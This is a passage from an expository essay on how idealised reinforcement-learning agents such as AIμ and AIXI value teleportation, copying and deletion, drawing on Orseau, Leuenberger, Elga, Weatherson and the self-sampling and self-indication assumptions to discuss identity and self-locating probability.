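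That result depends on what the robot would value after arriving. If it would then value its new slot instead of the old one, it would refuse to leave again. The robot in the old slot can foresee this and gives moving a value of zero. But if it would still value the old slot, it could move back at the next step and collect $R$ there. With $\gamma=0.9$, $R'=1$ and $R=3$, a robot that keeps travelling back and forth brings its old slot a reward of 3 at every second step, for a discounted total of about 14.2, compared with 10 for staying. Orseau's conclusion that the slot-centred agent always stays therefore fits an agent that values whichever slot it is in, rather than one that always values slot 1.

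### Copy, then delete

In copy-then-delete teleportation, the machine copies the robot's memory and processes to the new slot, and both robots are briefly active. The robot in the new slot receives $R$. The robot in the old slot receives nothing, and the machine then deletes it. If the robot stays where it is instead of teleporting, it receives $R'$.

Let $V$ be the copy-centred value of always copying. The two direct copies each have a weight of one half. The robot in the new slot receives $R$ and then faces the same choice again, so it contributes $R+\gamma V$, while the robot in the old slot contributes nothing:

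$$V=\tfrac12\,(R+\gamma V)+\tfrac12\cdot 0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad V=\frac{R}{2-\gamma}$$

Always staying is worth $R'/(1-\gamma)$, as before. Since every surviving robot faces the same choice again, no mixture of staying and copying can beat the better of these two policies. The agent copies itself exactly when

$$\frac{R}{2-\gamma}>\frac{R'}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad R>R'\,\frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

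which is the condition Orseau reports. With $\gamma=0.9$ the fraction is $1.1/0.1$, so copying has to pay more than 11 times as much as staying.

The slot-centred agent refuses no matter what it is offered, because its slot would receive one reward of zero and then be empty. It refuses whether the machine erases the old body immediately or a step later.

### Why a brief overlap costs so much

An engineer watching the two procedures might hardly notice a difference. Either way, a robot with all its memories ends up in the new slot with a reward of $R$. The only difference is that one procedure also leaves a robot idle in the old slot for one step.

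To see what the agent is being paid for, suppose it can make only one trip and will then stay where it is for good. With $\gamma=0.9$, never travelling is worth $10R'$. The robot that arrives in the new slot gets $R$ at once and can expect a further $9R'$. If the robot left behind can expect $x$ in total, the trip is worth $\tfrac12(R+9R')+\tfrac12x$. This is more than $10R'$ when

$$R>11R'-x$$

| What happens to the robot left behind | Its expected total $x$ | $R$ must exceed |
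|---|---|---|
| It earns $R'$ at every step, as usual | $10R'$ | $R'$ |
| It misses one reward, then carries on as usual | $9R'$ | $2R'$ |
| It earns $R'$ once more before the machine deletes it | $R'$ | $10R'$ |
| It earns nothing before the machine deletes it | $0$ | $11R'$ |

Most of the required reward compensates for the lost future of the robot left behind. Losing one reward raises the requirement only from $R'$ to $2R'$, and deletion adds the remaining $9R'$. The length of the overlap has no effect by itself. A robot that stood idle for a hundred steps before its deletion would also have an $x$ of zero, so the required reward would still be $11R'$.

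Cut-and-paste teleportation leaves the old body just as empty, but the agent loses nothing as a result. The machine erases the old body before it can become a second successor, so the robot in the new slot has all the weight instead of half.

The required factor can also be written as $1+1/(1-\gamma)$, so it grows with the agent's patience. It is 3 at $\gamma=0.5$, 101 at $\gamma=0.99$ and 1,001 at $\gamma=0.999$. A more patient agent loses more when half of the weight goes to a robot that has no long future.

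If the agent keeps copying itself, the weight it gives the surviving robot halves on every trip. After ten trips there is still exactly one robot, and it has received all ten rewards, but before the first trip the agent gives that robot a weight of only 1/1,024.

A lone robot would do the same calculation if it tossed a coin at every step, received $R$ on heads and died on tails. With $\gamma=1/2$ and $R=2$, this is the calculation for the risky action in Wyeth and Hutter's example. The copy-centred agent therefore treats the machine like a coin toss that kills it on tails, although the machine is not random and one robot survives every time.

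Parfit thought the dying man's prospect was about as good as ordinary survival, so he would probably regard this as a mistake. An agent that agreed with him would ask for little more than $R'$.

Orseau gave his audience a human version of the choice. Tonight a person will fall asleep in a grey room, where an automatic process will duplicate him. The left copy will wake in a blue room and receive $100,000. The right copy will wake in a red room, where someone will kill him painlessly. A copy-centred person who values an ordinary day at $200 and discounts each day by one part in 10,000 would want 10,001 days' worth, or just over $2 million, so he would turn the deal down. A person who cared only about his present body would need to know which copy keeps that body, a detail that Orseau leaves out. He would gladly accept if it were the left copy, but would refuse any sum if it were the right.

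All these figures assume that deletion is worth zero, so adding a constant to every reward can change the copy-centred agent's choice, as it can for the agents that Martin and colleagues studied. Suppose staying gives a reward of 1 and copying gives 5. With $\gamma=0.9$, the agent refuses. Subtracting 0.7 from every reward lowers the last reward of the robot left behind from 0 to −0.7. Staying for good is then worth 3 and a single trip is worth 3.15, so the agent accepts. The same subtraction would not change its choice about cut-and-paste teleportation, where it never expects deletion. If a subtraction made the reward for staying negative, the slot-centred agent would prefer to leave its slot empty and would move whatever it was offered.

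### Caring about copies, or expecting to become one

Orseau gives two readings of the equal weights. The agent may care about all its direct copies, or it may predict that it will become one of them without knowing which, and so give each the same probability.

The prediction reading explains why the weights add up to one, since the agent would become exactly one of the robots. But it is hard to see what AIμ could be uncertain about. It knows that one robot will be active in each slot and what will happen to both. Before the copying there is only one robot, and it may know exactly where it is. For the weight of one half to be a probability, there has to be a fact about which robot it will become, over and above everything that will happen to each of them. People who doubt that there is such a fact will not accept the reading. (Those who do accept it still disagree about whether the probabilities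 should be equal.)

The caring reading doesn't need a fact of this kind, but it doesn't explain why the agent averages its copies' rewards. An agent can care about every copy equally without averaging. A parent with two children doesn't usually care half as much about each as she would about an only child. If the agent added up its copies' rewards instead, the robot left behind would add nothing to the total. Always copying would then be worth $R/(1-\gamma)$, and the agent would accept whenever $R$ was greater than $R'$, as it does with cut-and-paste teleportation. The factor of 11 therefore comes from averaging.

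Adding has consequences of its own that designers may dislike. An agent that adds would rather become 20 robots that earn 0.1 each than remain one that earns 1. If an action doubled the number of copies at every step, and each copy earned the same small reward $r$, their total would be

$$2r+4\gamma r+8\gamma^2 r+\dots$$

which grows without limit once $\gamma$ is 1/2 or more. Two plans of this kind would both have infinite value, and the agent could no longer use value to choose between them.

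Averaging avoids the infinities, but it makes the reward needed to justify a trip depend on robots that the traveller will never meet. Suppose the machine sends out ten replicas instead of one, each of which receives $R$ and survives, and deletes only the robot left behind. The deleted robot's share of the weight falls from one half to one eleventh. At $\gamma=0.9$, the value of $R$ needed to justify a single trip falls from $11R'$ to $2R'$. This drop makes sense on the prediction reading, because the agent is now much less likely to become the robot that dies. But on the caring reading, it is strange that the death of one copy should matter less because nine more are safe.

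The two readings of the weights, as probabilities or as degrees of care, also fit different behaviour after the split. The robot left behind is not an ancestor of the robot in the new slot, so the copy-centred formula gives it no reason to care what happens there. Suppose it could give up 0.1 of its own reward so that the other robot received 1 more. Before the copying, the agent would have wanted it to do this, since both robots counted equally. Afterwards, the robot left behind refuses. This makes sense if the weights were probabilities, because the robot has found out which one it became. It is harder to explain if they measured care, because the robot stopped caring about the other within a single step, though the other hadn't changed. Orseau's rule that agents don't interact excludes such cases from the framework.

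A designer can also value copies only as a means to an end. Wolfe et al. (2023) study an agent that makes identical copies of itself to carry out a single task, since one copy might fail in a noisy environment. Their learning algorithm weighs the benefits and drawbacks of making another copy. If each copy had an independent 50% chance of finishing the task, a second copy would raise the chance of success from 50% to 75%, and a third to 87.5%. An agent like this doesn't need to know which robot it will become, and losing a copy matters to it only if the loss affects the task.

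### Does the value function already assume the answer?

Orseau introduced the experiments to investigate identity. In his set-up, a rational agent can earn a reward by taking an action that also has other consequences. If the agent refuses to act, Orseau reasons that something in those consequences does not preserve identity, because the agent that would receive the reward is not the one that has to act.

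An obvious objection is that the designer has already decided the agent's choice by specifying its value function. The slot-centred agent refuses to teleport because its value function leaves out rewards in other slots, and the copy-centred agent agrees because its value function includes them. Two people who disagree about whether teleportation kills the traveller or transports him could check both derivations, find no error, and still disagree.

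Whether an agent refuses is also an unreliable sign of what it counts as itself. The copy-centred agent with $\gamma=0.9$ refuses copy-then-delete teleportation when offered five times its usual reward. It counts both resulting robots as its own future, but the reward is too low for it to accept. A slot-centred agent that receives negative rewards at home agrees to teleport, even though it counts nothing that happens in the new slot as its own.

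Orseau's conclusions are more modest than his original test. He holds that identity concerns what an agent predicts about its future, and that different agents have different notions of it. *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* likewise concludes that the agents' decisions depend on what they believe their futures will be, which depends on how the designer defines the value function. On this view, the experiments show what each definition implies, and an implication can be a reason to reject a definition. For example, an agent that values all copies equally loses 11 times as much on a trip if the machine erases the old body one step late. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to reject equal weights, or at least to stop averaging.

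Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, tries to derive the weights instead of leaving them to a designer. He represents an agent at each moment by a *mind-state*, a string of bits that encodes the state of its brain or computer. The value of being in mind-state $a$ is

$$V(a)=\sum_b w(b\mid a)\,u(b)$$

where $u(b)$ is the utility of mind-state $b$ and the weight $w(b\mid a)$ measures how much an agent in $a$ should care about it. Leuenberger assumes that a random program generates the sequence of mind-states. From this he concludes that the weight is proportional, up to constant factors, to $2^{-K(b\mid a)}$, where $K(b\mid a)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $b$ from $a$. An agent should therefore care most about the minds that are easiest to compute from its own.

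He applies this to Parfit's simple teletransportation, in which nobody stays behind. The test takes the expected weight that a traveller gives to his mind-state two days later if he teleports in the meantime, and divides it by the expected weight he would give it if he stayed at home. If the ratio is close to one, teleporting can be an acceptable way to travel, and if it is close to zero, teleporting is in this sense equivalent to suicide.

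Nobody has calculated the ratio. If the trip made the later mind-state five bits harder to compute, the ratio would be about 1/32, but the unknown constant factors could easily be larger than that. Leuenberger admits numerical answers would require efficient approximations that do not yet exist. He also accepts that no experiment could decide between rival models of identity, so he keeps them all in a mixture that gives simpler ones more weight.

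Leuenberger's formula still depends on a choice about what matters. People who believe they survive only as long as their bodies do will not change their minds because a short program computes the replica's mind-state from their own. His weights also apply to any other sufficiently similar mind, including other people's, and he uses them to ask whether a rational agent should care about everyone's welfare or only its own.

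## What does an agent learn from having been teleported many times?

AIμ knows what a teleporter will do before its first trip, but AIXI has to learn this from its record of past trips. Copy-then-delete teleportation distorts that record because, after every trip, the machine deletes one of the two robots along with whatever that robot has just seen.

### Why AIXI never expects to be the robot left behind

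Orseau had to define AIμ's future before applying it, but he can apply AIXI without doing so because AIXI works from a single history of actions and percepts, and every robot has one. A program in AIXI's mixture may simulate a factory of robots, but it must still output one stream of percepts.

In cut-and-paste teleportation, staying gives a reward of $R'$ and moving gives $R$. Let $q$ be the environment that pays exactly these rewards for ever, and let $w_q$ be the weight that AIXI gives to $q$ and to everything that no future experience could distinguish from it. Let $w_{\text{other}}$ be the weight of all the remaining environments. In $q$, AIXI's prospects from the next step on are the same whichever action it takes now, so we can call their value $V$. With rewards between 0 and 1, no environment is worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$. Staying is therefore worth at most $w_q(R'+\gamma V)+w_{\text{other}}/(1-\gamma)$,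 and moving is worth at least $w_q(R+\gamma V)$. AIXI moves if

$$R>R'+\frac{w_{\text{other}}}{w_q}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards of 0.50 for staying and 0.52 for teleporting, AIXI teleports once the other environments have less than 1/500 of the weight of $q$. Orseau proves that a long enough history can bring this ratio below any limit, because it can contradict the heaviest of these other environments one after another. After such a history, AIXI teleports whenever $R$ exceeds $R'$ by more than a tiny margin. The proof shows only that such a history exists, and AIXI might not produce it on its own. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior could keep AIXI from ever trying the machine, in which case engineers would have to force the first trips.

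The result is the same for copy-then-delete teleportation, where the copy-centred AIμ with $\gamma=0.9$ would teleport only for more than eleven times its usual reward. Only the robot in the new slot survives to be offered another trip, and its record contains $R$ after every trip. Cut-and-paste teleportation would have produced the same record, so AIXI draws the same conclusion. *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* states that AIXI "never expects to be deleted".

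A simpler learner shows how strong this expectation can become. It assumes that each trip yields $R$ with some fixed but unknown probability, and at first it finds every probability equally plausible. After $n$ trips that all yielded $R$, it expects the next one to do so with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which is about 92% after ten trips and 99.9% after a thousand. But each trip produces two robots that remember having this expectation, and one of them gets nothing. That robot finds out at once, but the machine deletes it before it can use what it learned on another trip.

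It is unclear whether the expectation is a mistake. Every forecast in the surviving robot's record came true, and someone who agrees with Parfit that the dying man's prospect is nearly as good as survival may see nothing to correct. Orseau calls AIXI's attitude an "anthropic bias" on his slide, but adds a question mark.

The confidence of an agent that has been teleported many times differs from the optimism of the robots that survived ten presses of a button. Survival was good evidence of a safe button because very few robots with deadly buttons got that far. But if 1,024 robots go through a machine that moves them and another 1,024 go through a machine that copies them and deletes the originals, each machine has 1,024 robots with perfect records after ten trips, even though the second has deleted 10,240 robots. A perfect record therefore doesn't change the odds between the two machines.

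### A body lost without a trace

AIXI's original body can thus be destroyed without AIXI receiving any percept of the loss. In the anvil problem, similar ignorance could end its percepts permanently. In teleportation, the percepts continue in the new slot, as AIXI expected, so its ignorance doesn't reduce its reward as long as the machine works.

The record does contain evidence about whether the machine works. Suppose that on 1% of trips the machine erased the old body and then failed to start the new one. A robot would complete 1,000 trips with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. A thousand safe arrivals therefore favour a perfect machine over this one by 23,000 to 1. A failure of this kind ends the robot's line altogether, whereas deleting the robot in the old slot always leaves another with a perfect record. The traveller can use its record to judge how reliably it will arrive,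 but learns nothing about what happens to the body it leaves at home. (Even its estimate of the arrival rate will eventually be too hopeful if the machine really does fail at times, because of the selection effect that Martin and colleagues described.)

A camera in the old room could fill the gap by sending pictures to the new slot, or a technician could telephone. AIXI would soon learn that a robot in the old room stops moving whenever it presses the button. But this would change its choice only if it affected the reward. If the technicians deducted 0.05 for every body they had to clear away, the reward for the trip would fall from 0.52 to 0.47, and AIXI would stay at home for 0.50. Without the deduction, it would keep travelling, even though it had learned that the robot would stop.

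AIXI also can't learn from the pictures that it might have been the robot on the screen, because they would look the same whether or not there had been any such danger.

### Learners that know about the copies

Orseau expects a learning agent that considers every computable environment to behave much like AIXI, whether its value function is copy-centred or slot-centred, because nothing it observes reveals that copies exist. He therefore gives the agent this information by restricting its hypotheses to copy-then-delete environments, all of which include the robot left behind and give the same rewards. The hypotheses differ only in which slot numbers they assign to a robot that stays, to the paid robot after a trip, and to the one left behind. A robot can't see its slot number, so its percepts are never evidence for one numbering over another.

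The numbering makes no difference to the copy-centred learner, so it makes the same choices as the copy-centred AIμ. At $\gamma=0.9$ it requires more than $11R'$ to teleport the first time, and still does after a thousand trips that all brought high rewards. AIXI, with an identical record, would teleport for slightly more than $R'$. The copy-centred learner was certain from the start that each trip leaves a second robot behind, and never having been that robot gives it no reason to revise that belief.

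The slot-centred learner values only what happens in slot 1, and only for as long as it has been there without a break. When it plans, it ignores every environment in which its past actions would already have taken it out of slot 1. Suppose engineers have made it teleport at every step so far. After the first trip, it ignores environments that send the paid robot to slot 2, but still considers those that keep the paid robot in slot 1 and put the doomed one elsewhere. It therefore plans as though teleporting has always left it where it was. It can't assume the same about staying, because some of the remaining environments would move it to slot 2 the first time it chose to stay.

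Orseau proves that if both actions give the same reward, and engineers force this agent to follow any fixed computable policy for long enough, it will keep following that policy forever after they stop. This holds whether the policy is to always teleport or to never teleport.

Some invented numbers show how the proof works. Suppose the environments in which the habit would keep the agent in slot 1 forever have a total weight of 1. In 20% of them, by weight, breaking the habit would move the agent out of slot 1, and in the other 80% either action is safe. Environments in which the habit has worked so far but will fail at some later step have weight $\varepsilon$. Keeping the habit is worth at least $R/(1-\gamma)$, and breaking it is worth at most $(0.8+\varepsilon)R/(1-\gamma)$. $\varepsilon$ shrinks as training lasts longer, and once it is below 0.2 the agent keeps the habit. The theorem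 doesn't cover unequal rewards. In this example, once $\varepsilon$ is negligible, an agent trained to teleport would stop teleporting if staying gave more than 1.25 times the reward.

In the environment Orseau uses, the paid robot moves up one slot on each trip. After a thousand trips the agent is in slot 1,001, and slot 1 has been empty since just after the first trip. A slot-centred AIμ would never have left slot 1. The learner still plans for slot 1 because it believes (Orseau's word is "hopes") that it has always been there. Orseau compares its reluctance to change to a fear of the unknown.

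His term for this is identity defined by habituation. The agent hasn't discovered this identity from its percepts, since they had the same probability under every numbering of the slots. It reaches its conclusion by combining a list of what it did with the assumption that it never left its slot, which is what's in question. Someone who argues that sleep can't end a person's existence, because he has always been the one who woke up, makes the same assumption.

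### A thousand nights in the blue room

Orseau extended his example of the blue and red rooms in a similar way. Suppose someone has forced the man through the duplication on 1,000 nights without pay, and he remembers waking in the blue room, as the left copy, every morning. He may choose whether to be duplicated again the next night, with the same $100,000 for the copy in the blue room and the same painless death for the copy in the red room. Does he accept? Does he still accept after hearing that, on this night, the left copy will go to the red room and the right copy to the blue one?

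Orseau's slides pose both questions without answering them. The man can't answer the second from past experience, because he has always been the left copy and has always woken in the blue room, and until now the two went together.

| What happens to him each night | Probability of his 1,000 blue mornings | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| He always becomes the left copy | 1 | he wakes in the red room |
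| He always becomes the copy that survives | 1 | he wakes in the blue room |
| Chance decides which copy he becomes | $2^{-1000}$ | he wakes in either, at even odds |
| One man becomes two, and nothing further decides which is he | 1, since some copy was bound to have this record | a man with his memories wakes in each room |

The record can't separate the first two rows, because both gave it a probability of 1. The morning after the swap is a biased test, because only the man who wakes in the blue room survives to report his conclusion. He will conclude that he follows the survivor, while the man who wakes in the red room will conclude that he follows the left copy. Everyone who comes out of such an experiment will therefore report that he goes wherever the blue room is. AIXI became optimistic about teleporters in the same way.

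A copy-centred man values both copies equally, so he doesn't need to choose between the rows, and neither the thousand nights nor the swap changes his price.

### Which probability applies to the record?

The man's record seems to be strong evidence against the third row. If its probability is $2^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-301}$, he can be more certain that chance doesn't decide which copy he becomes than he is of anything in physics. But if the probability is calculated as in the fourth row, his record was inevitable and he learns nothing from it.

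Nobody would dispute the tiny number in a variant without duplication. Suppose a coin toss sends the man to one of the two rooms each night, and he dies if it is the red one. Hardly anyone would survive ten nights, let alone a thousand, and an onlooker who saw a man do it should suspect that the coin is unfair. With duplication, the procedure always leaves a man with a perfect record, so an onlooker who knows the procedure would not be surprised to see him. If the onlooker had also listed every awakening, the list would contain 1,000 in the blue room and 1,000 in the red.

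The disagreement matters to someone who doesn't know which procedure he has been through. Suppose he has woken ten times in the blue room and thought the coin and the duplicator equally likely beforehand. On one view, the duplicator was certain to produce his record because some copy was bound to have it, so the ten mornings favour the duplicator by 1,024 to 1. On the other, chance assigned him to a copy each night, so his record had probability 1/1,024 under either procedure and the odds stay even. Counting people supports the 1,024 to 1 answer. If 1,024 men go through each procedure, on average one will emerge from the coin tosses and exactly 1,024 from the duplicator. If every survivor bets on the duplicator, 1,024 will win and, on average, one will lose.

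Defenders of the small number can reply that although someone was bound to have this record, it did not have to be him. Their reply assumes that there is a fact about which copy he became each night. *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2026) describes an experiment that challenges this assumption. A woman called Freya enters a closed laboratory, which duplicates her and puts one copy on each side of the room. From outside, a physicist called Wigner asks which side she is on, and the laboratory destroys whichever copy is slower to reply. Wigner doesn't know about the duplication, so he treats Freya's side of the room as a single random variable, left or right. But there are two variables, one for each Freya, so "the probability that she is on the right" is undefined.

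The same holds in the coloured rooms. Each night there are two men, and one will certainly see blue and the other red. The description of the machine contains no probability of one half. Someone has to add a rule for which man counts as "he", and applying that rule a thousand times gives $2^{-1000}$.

Another experiment in Müller's slides raises doubt about whether the rule always has something to describe. One copy of Freya wakes in a blue room and the other in a green one. The experimenters put both back to sleep, erase what they saw, and merge them into a single woman. She has good reason to think she is the person who arrived that morning, but she can't say which colour she woke up to, since she continues both copies equally.

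*Algorithmic idealism* (2024), an earlier paper on Müller's programme, rejects as absurd the idea that nothing can be said about what people should expect when a machine is about to duplicate them. It introduces a postulate to supply the missing probabilities. A believer in the third row could adopt a postulate too. The man's blue mornings would then count against that postulate only if its defender also accepted that his record was improbable for *him*, which no measurement of the rooms could show.

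### A world in which every record occurs

Suppose now that the man in the red room lives, and that the machine duplicates every man again each night. After ten nights there are 1,024 men, one for each possible sequence of ten blue and red mornings.

Orseau describes a world like this for robots and calls it the *universal environment*. At each step $t$, whatever the robots do, the environment copies each robot from its slot $i$ into slots $i$ and $2^{t-1}+i$. The robot in slot $i$ then observes 0, and the robot in the other slot observes 1.

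He proves that this world imitates every deterministic single-agent environment whose observations are 0s and 1s. At any time, exactly one robot has a history that fits the imitated environment. Before the first step there is only one robot, and its empty history fits trivially. If exactly one robot's history fits at some step, the imitated environment would return either 0 or 1 after that robot's next action. One of the robot's two copies sees that digit and the other doesn't, so again exactly one history fits. For example, if a chess program sends its moves in binary, one robot in the universal environment has so far seen exactly what it would have seen in a game against that program, and it may believe that it is winning even though there is no opponent or board.

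An agent's record of past teleportations doesn't help it predict what it will see next. Even if a robot's record has matched a chess program's moves so far, one of its successors will see the next digit of the program's move and the other will see the opposite digit. The same is true of a robot that has seen only noise. Whatever method the robots use to predict a digit, the prediction fails for exactly half of them at every step. Their actions can't help either, because both digits follow every action.

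Orseau ends the talk by asking how AIXI would behave in this world. Presumably each AIXI would fit simple programs to its own record. The one in slot 1 has seen only zeros and would be almost sure that it will see another zero, which is correct for one of its two successors. The one with the chess record would keep choosing good moves.

Orseau also compares the universal environment with a world in which a single robot watches a fair coin. Any particular record of $t$ tosses has probability $2^{-t}$ in the single-robot world, but some robot in the universal environment is certain to have it. Orseau takes the record's probability in the universal environment to be 1, so nothing the robot sees can ever reduce that environment's weight. He remarks that this raises questions about what anyone can truly know about the world.

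There is also a problem with the claim that a record has probability 1 whenever some copy was bound to have it. Suppose someone watches an ordinary coin and initially thinks it a billion times more likely that the coin is fair than that she lives in the universal environment. Under this rule, each toss doubles the odds in favour of the universal environment, however the coin lands. After thirty tosses the two are about equally likely, and after forty the odds are 1,100 to 1 that she is being duplicated at every toss, though forty tosses of a coin give her no reason to believe that. Probability 1 seemed right for the man in the blue room, but it can't be right for every record that some copy was bound to have.

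Hutter offers one way to separate the two cases. As Leuenberger summarises it, theories with a vast number of universes lack predictive power, so a complete theory must also include instructions for finding the observer's own experience within the world it describes. The length of these instructions counts against the theory. Picking out one robot with a typical forty-digit record among $2^{40}$ robots takes about forty bits, which cancels the advantage the universal environment had gained over the coin. In the blue room, "the one who is still alive" picks out the man as easily after a thousand nights as after one. By this accounting, his record requires almost no extra bits and has a probability close to 1, while a typical record in the universal environment has a probability close to $2^{-t}$. (A robot that has seen only zeros is an exception, because it is in slot 1, which takes very few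 bits to name.) Someone who believes that chance decides which copy he becomes can still reject Hutter's method, and the general rules for such probabilities are also disputed.

### The quantum Mars teleporter

*The Quantum Mars Teleporter*, a post on LessWrong, proposes an experiment to settle whether a perfect copy of a person is the same person. A machine scans a traveller on Earth and builds a perfect copy on Mars. A quantum event then destroys the original with probability 0.999. According to the post, if the copy is a different person, the traveller should always find himself alive on Earth, and if the copy is the same person, he should find himself on Mars about 99.9% of the time. He could become as certain as he liked by repeating the experiment.

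The claim about Earth depends on two assumptions. The first is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. The second is quantum immortality, the idea that a person always finds himself in a branch where he has survived. Quantum immortality is controversial even among people who accept many worlds. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* examines whether someone who takes an austere view of many worlds can reject quantum immortality without contradiction.

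Even if both assumptions are true, the experiment fails. In every branch, a man wakes on Mars and remembers pressing the button. In branches with a total weight of 0.001, a man also wakes on Earth. As one commenter on the post observed, nothing else happens. People who think the copy is the traveller and people who think he isn't agree on all of this, including what each man will see and say, so neither man's observations can be evidence for one view over the other.

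The post gets different predictions by changing who "I" refers to. If the copy is somebody else, "I" refers only to the man who entered the machine, and he never sees Mars. But the man on Mars also says "I", and he has to decide what to believe. If the post's figures applied to him, his probability of waking on Mars would be 0 if the copy is somebody else, so seeing Mars once would prove that he is the original traveller. The post rejects this conclusion. It accepts that waking on Mars proves nothing, because a copy gains no new information, but maintains that waking on Earth would still be strong evidence.

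It defends this asymmetry with an analogy. Someone who takes $100 from a table is probably a thief, but leaving it there doesn't show that he is honest. Leaving it does count slightly in his favour, though. Suppose a thief would take the money 1% of the time and an honest person never would. If the chance that the man is a thief was 50% to begin with, it falls to 49.7% when he leaves the money. Likewise, if waking on Earth is evidence that the copy is someone else, waking on Mars has to be at least some evidence that he isn't.

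Repeating the experiment only produces more people who disagree. A man on Earth who presses the button ten times survives every press with probability $10^{-30}$. In the branches where he does, he may be convinced that copies are other people, while ten men on Mars with equally good memories may be just as convinced of the opposite. The post's non-quantum version has the same problem. The experimenters make a million copies, and when the original learns that he is the original, he takes this as million-to-one evidence that the copies are not him. But exactly one person receives that news in every run, whichever theory is true.

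Repeated survival gives the survivor on Earth good evidence that the machine is faulty. Suppose he initially thought there was one chance in a million that a loose wire had disabled the part that destroys the original. Each time he survives, the odds in favour of the loose wire rise by a factor of 1,000. After two survivals they are about even, and after four they are a million to one. The post suggests that surviving against odds of a trillion to one, the equivalent of four survivals, would be evidence for many worlds. But a technician who has watched all four from beside the machine should check for a loose wire, which explains them better. Quantum immortality gives her no reason to expect them, since it concerns only what the traveller himself will experience.

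One commenter objected that an outside description leaves out what matters, and was sure that the traveller's stream of consciousness continues on Mars. A writer in Utah State Magazine is just as sure that it ends, but accepts that no onlooker could test this. The physicist Vlatko Vedral writes in *Only the soul gets teleported* that the traveller couldn't test it by introspection either, if a person is nothing more than his quantum state.

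An onlooker can count the bodies, inspect the machine's wiring and question whoever is alive on each planet. The man who wakes can look out of the window to see which planet he is on, and he can use his record of arrivals to estimate how often the machine delivers someone. All of these checks would give the same results whether the man on Mars is the one who entered the machine or somebody else.

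## What probability should an agent give to being a particular copy?

Two robots that wake in identical rooms with the same memories can only keep whatever odds of being the original they started with. Many people would set those odds at fifty-fifty, but it is harder to say why. Someone who gives a coin even odds can cite a long record of tosses, but the robots have no such record because every run of the experiment produces exactly one original and one copy.

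### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The philosopher Adam Elga defends the even split in *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004). In his story, Dr. Evil is in a fortress on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when philosophers on Earth send him a message. They have made a perfect duplicate of him, called Dup, and put Dup in a replica of the fortress, where his experiences are exactly like Dr. Evil's. They will torture Dup unless he surrenders. Dup is reading the same message, so each man must ask whether he is the one on the moon. Elga holds that Dr. Evil should give a probability of one half to being Dup, and should therefore surrender.

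Under his general principle, called *indifference*, people who live in the same possible world and cannot tell their situations apart from the inside should each give equal probability to being any one of those people.

Elga argues from a biased coin, rather than simply saying that there is no reason to prefer one answer. While a man named Al is asleep, researchers toss a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, and they duplicate him whatever the result. In the morning, Al and the duplicate wake in the same state of mind. The coin had nothing to do with the duplication, so each man should give heads a probability of 10%, and should still do so if he learns which man he is. Let $q$ be the probability each man gives to being Al.

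Now suppose the researchers let only one man wake. After heads they wake Al and keep the duplicate in a coma, and after tails they do the reverse. Elga holds that the man who wakes should again give heads 10%, since somebody was going to wake with these memories either way. But he now knows that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails. A man in the original version who learned that he was in one of these two situations would know the same thing, so he should give heads 10% too:

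$$\frac{0.1\,q}{0.1\,q+0.9\,(1-q)}=0.1$$

The only solution is $q=1/2$. If the man had started with $q=0.9$, the fraction would be 0.5, and he would have to raise his probability for heads from 10% to 50%.

Someone who favors $q=0.9$ might accept that result. They could reply that if the man is probably Al, he was more likely to wake after heads than after tails, so waking is evidence for heads. Elga's argument persuades only people who already agree that waking gives the man no evidence about the coin.

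One of Brian Weatherson's objections in *Should We Respond to Evil with Indifference?* (2005) is that indifference confuses uncertainty with risk. A gambler at a roulette wheel takes a risk, since he knows the chances. Someone who doesn't know the chances is uncertain, and ignorance alone gives him no reason to treat the possibilities as equally likely. On this view, Al may have no single value for $q$. If his values for $q$ range from 0.1 to 0.9, then once he learns that he is in one of the two situations, his probability for heads ranges from about 1% to 50%. He has no reason to accept Elga's claim that it must be exactly 10%.

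Weatherson also argues that indifference leads to incoherence in some puzzle cases, such as those with infinitely many duplicates. Equal probabilities for the duplicates add up to infinity if each is positive and to zero if each is zero. Müller describes a case where it is unclear which copies to count. A machine makes an endless series of copies, each very slightly less like the original than the one before. Indifference requires a boundary between copies the agent can and cannot distinguish from itself, but the series does not provide one.

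Weatherson also has doubts about Elga's notion of evidence. Perhaps a man who sees the surface of the moon has evidence that a man looking at a replica lacks, even if neither can tell which man he is. This objection doesn't apply to the robots, because their evidence is by definition their record of actions and percepts, which is the same for both. The complaint about uncertainty does apply to them, so a designer could give a robot a range of probabilities instead of one number, though the robot would then need another rule for choosing what to do.

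### One body on heads, two on tails

Indifference divides probability equally among the copies in one possible world, but it does not determine how likely each world is when some contain more copies than others.

Suppose engineers toss a fair coin while a robot is switched off. On heads, they start the robot in one body, A. On tails, they start it in two bodies, A and B, in identical rooms. The robot knows the procedure and has just been switched on. What probability should it give to tails?

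The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the two standard answers. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, an agent should reason as if it were a random member of the observers that actually exist (or of some chosen class of them). The coin determines which world is actual, so each world keeps its probability of 1/2, and the two bodies in the tails world split that world's 1/2 equally. Under the *self-indication assumption*, an agent should also take its own existence as evidence for worlds with more observers. The tails world has twice as many, so it gets twice the weight.

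| | Heads, body A | Tails, body A | Tails, body B | Tails in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Self-indication | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Repeating the experiment would not settle the matter. After 1,000 runs, the engineers would have seen about 500 heads, 500 tails and 1,500 awakenings, of which about 1,000 followed tails. A defender of 1/2 would cite the half of runs in which the coin landed tails, and a defender of 2/3 would cite the two thirds of awakenings that followed tails. They agree on these figures but disagree about whether the robot's probability should match the share of runs or the share of awakenings. More runs would tend to bring the two shares closer to 1/2 and 2/3 without showing which one the robot should use.

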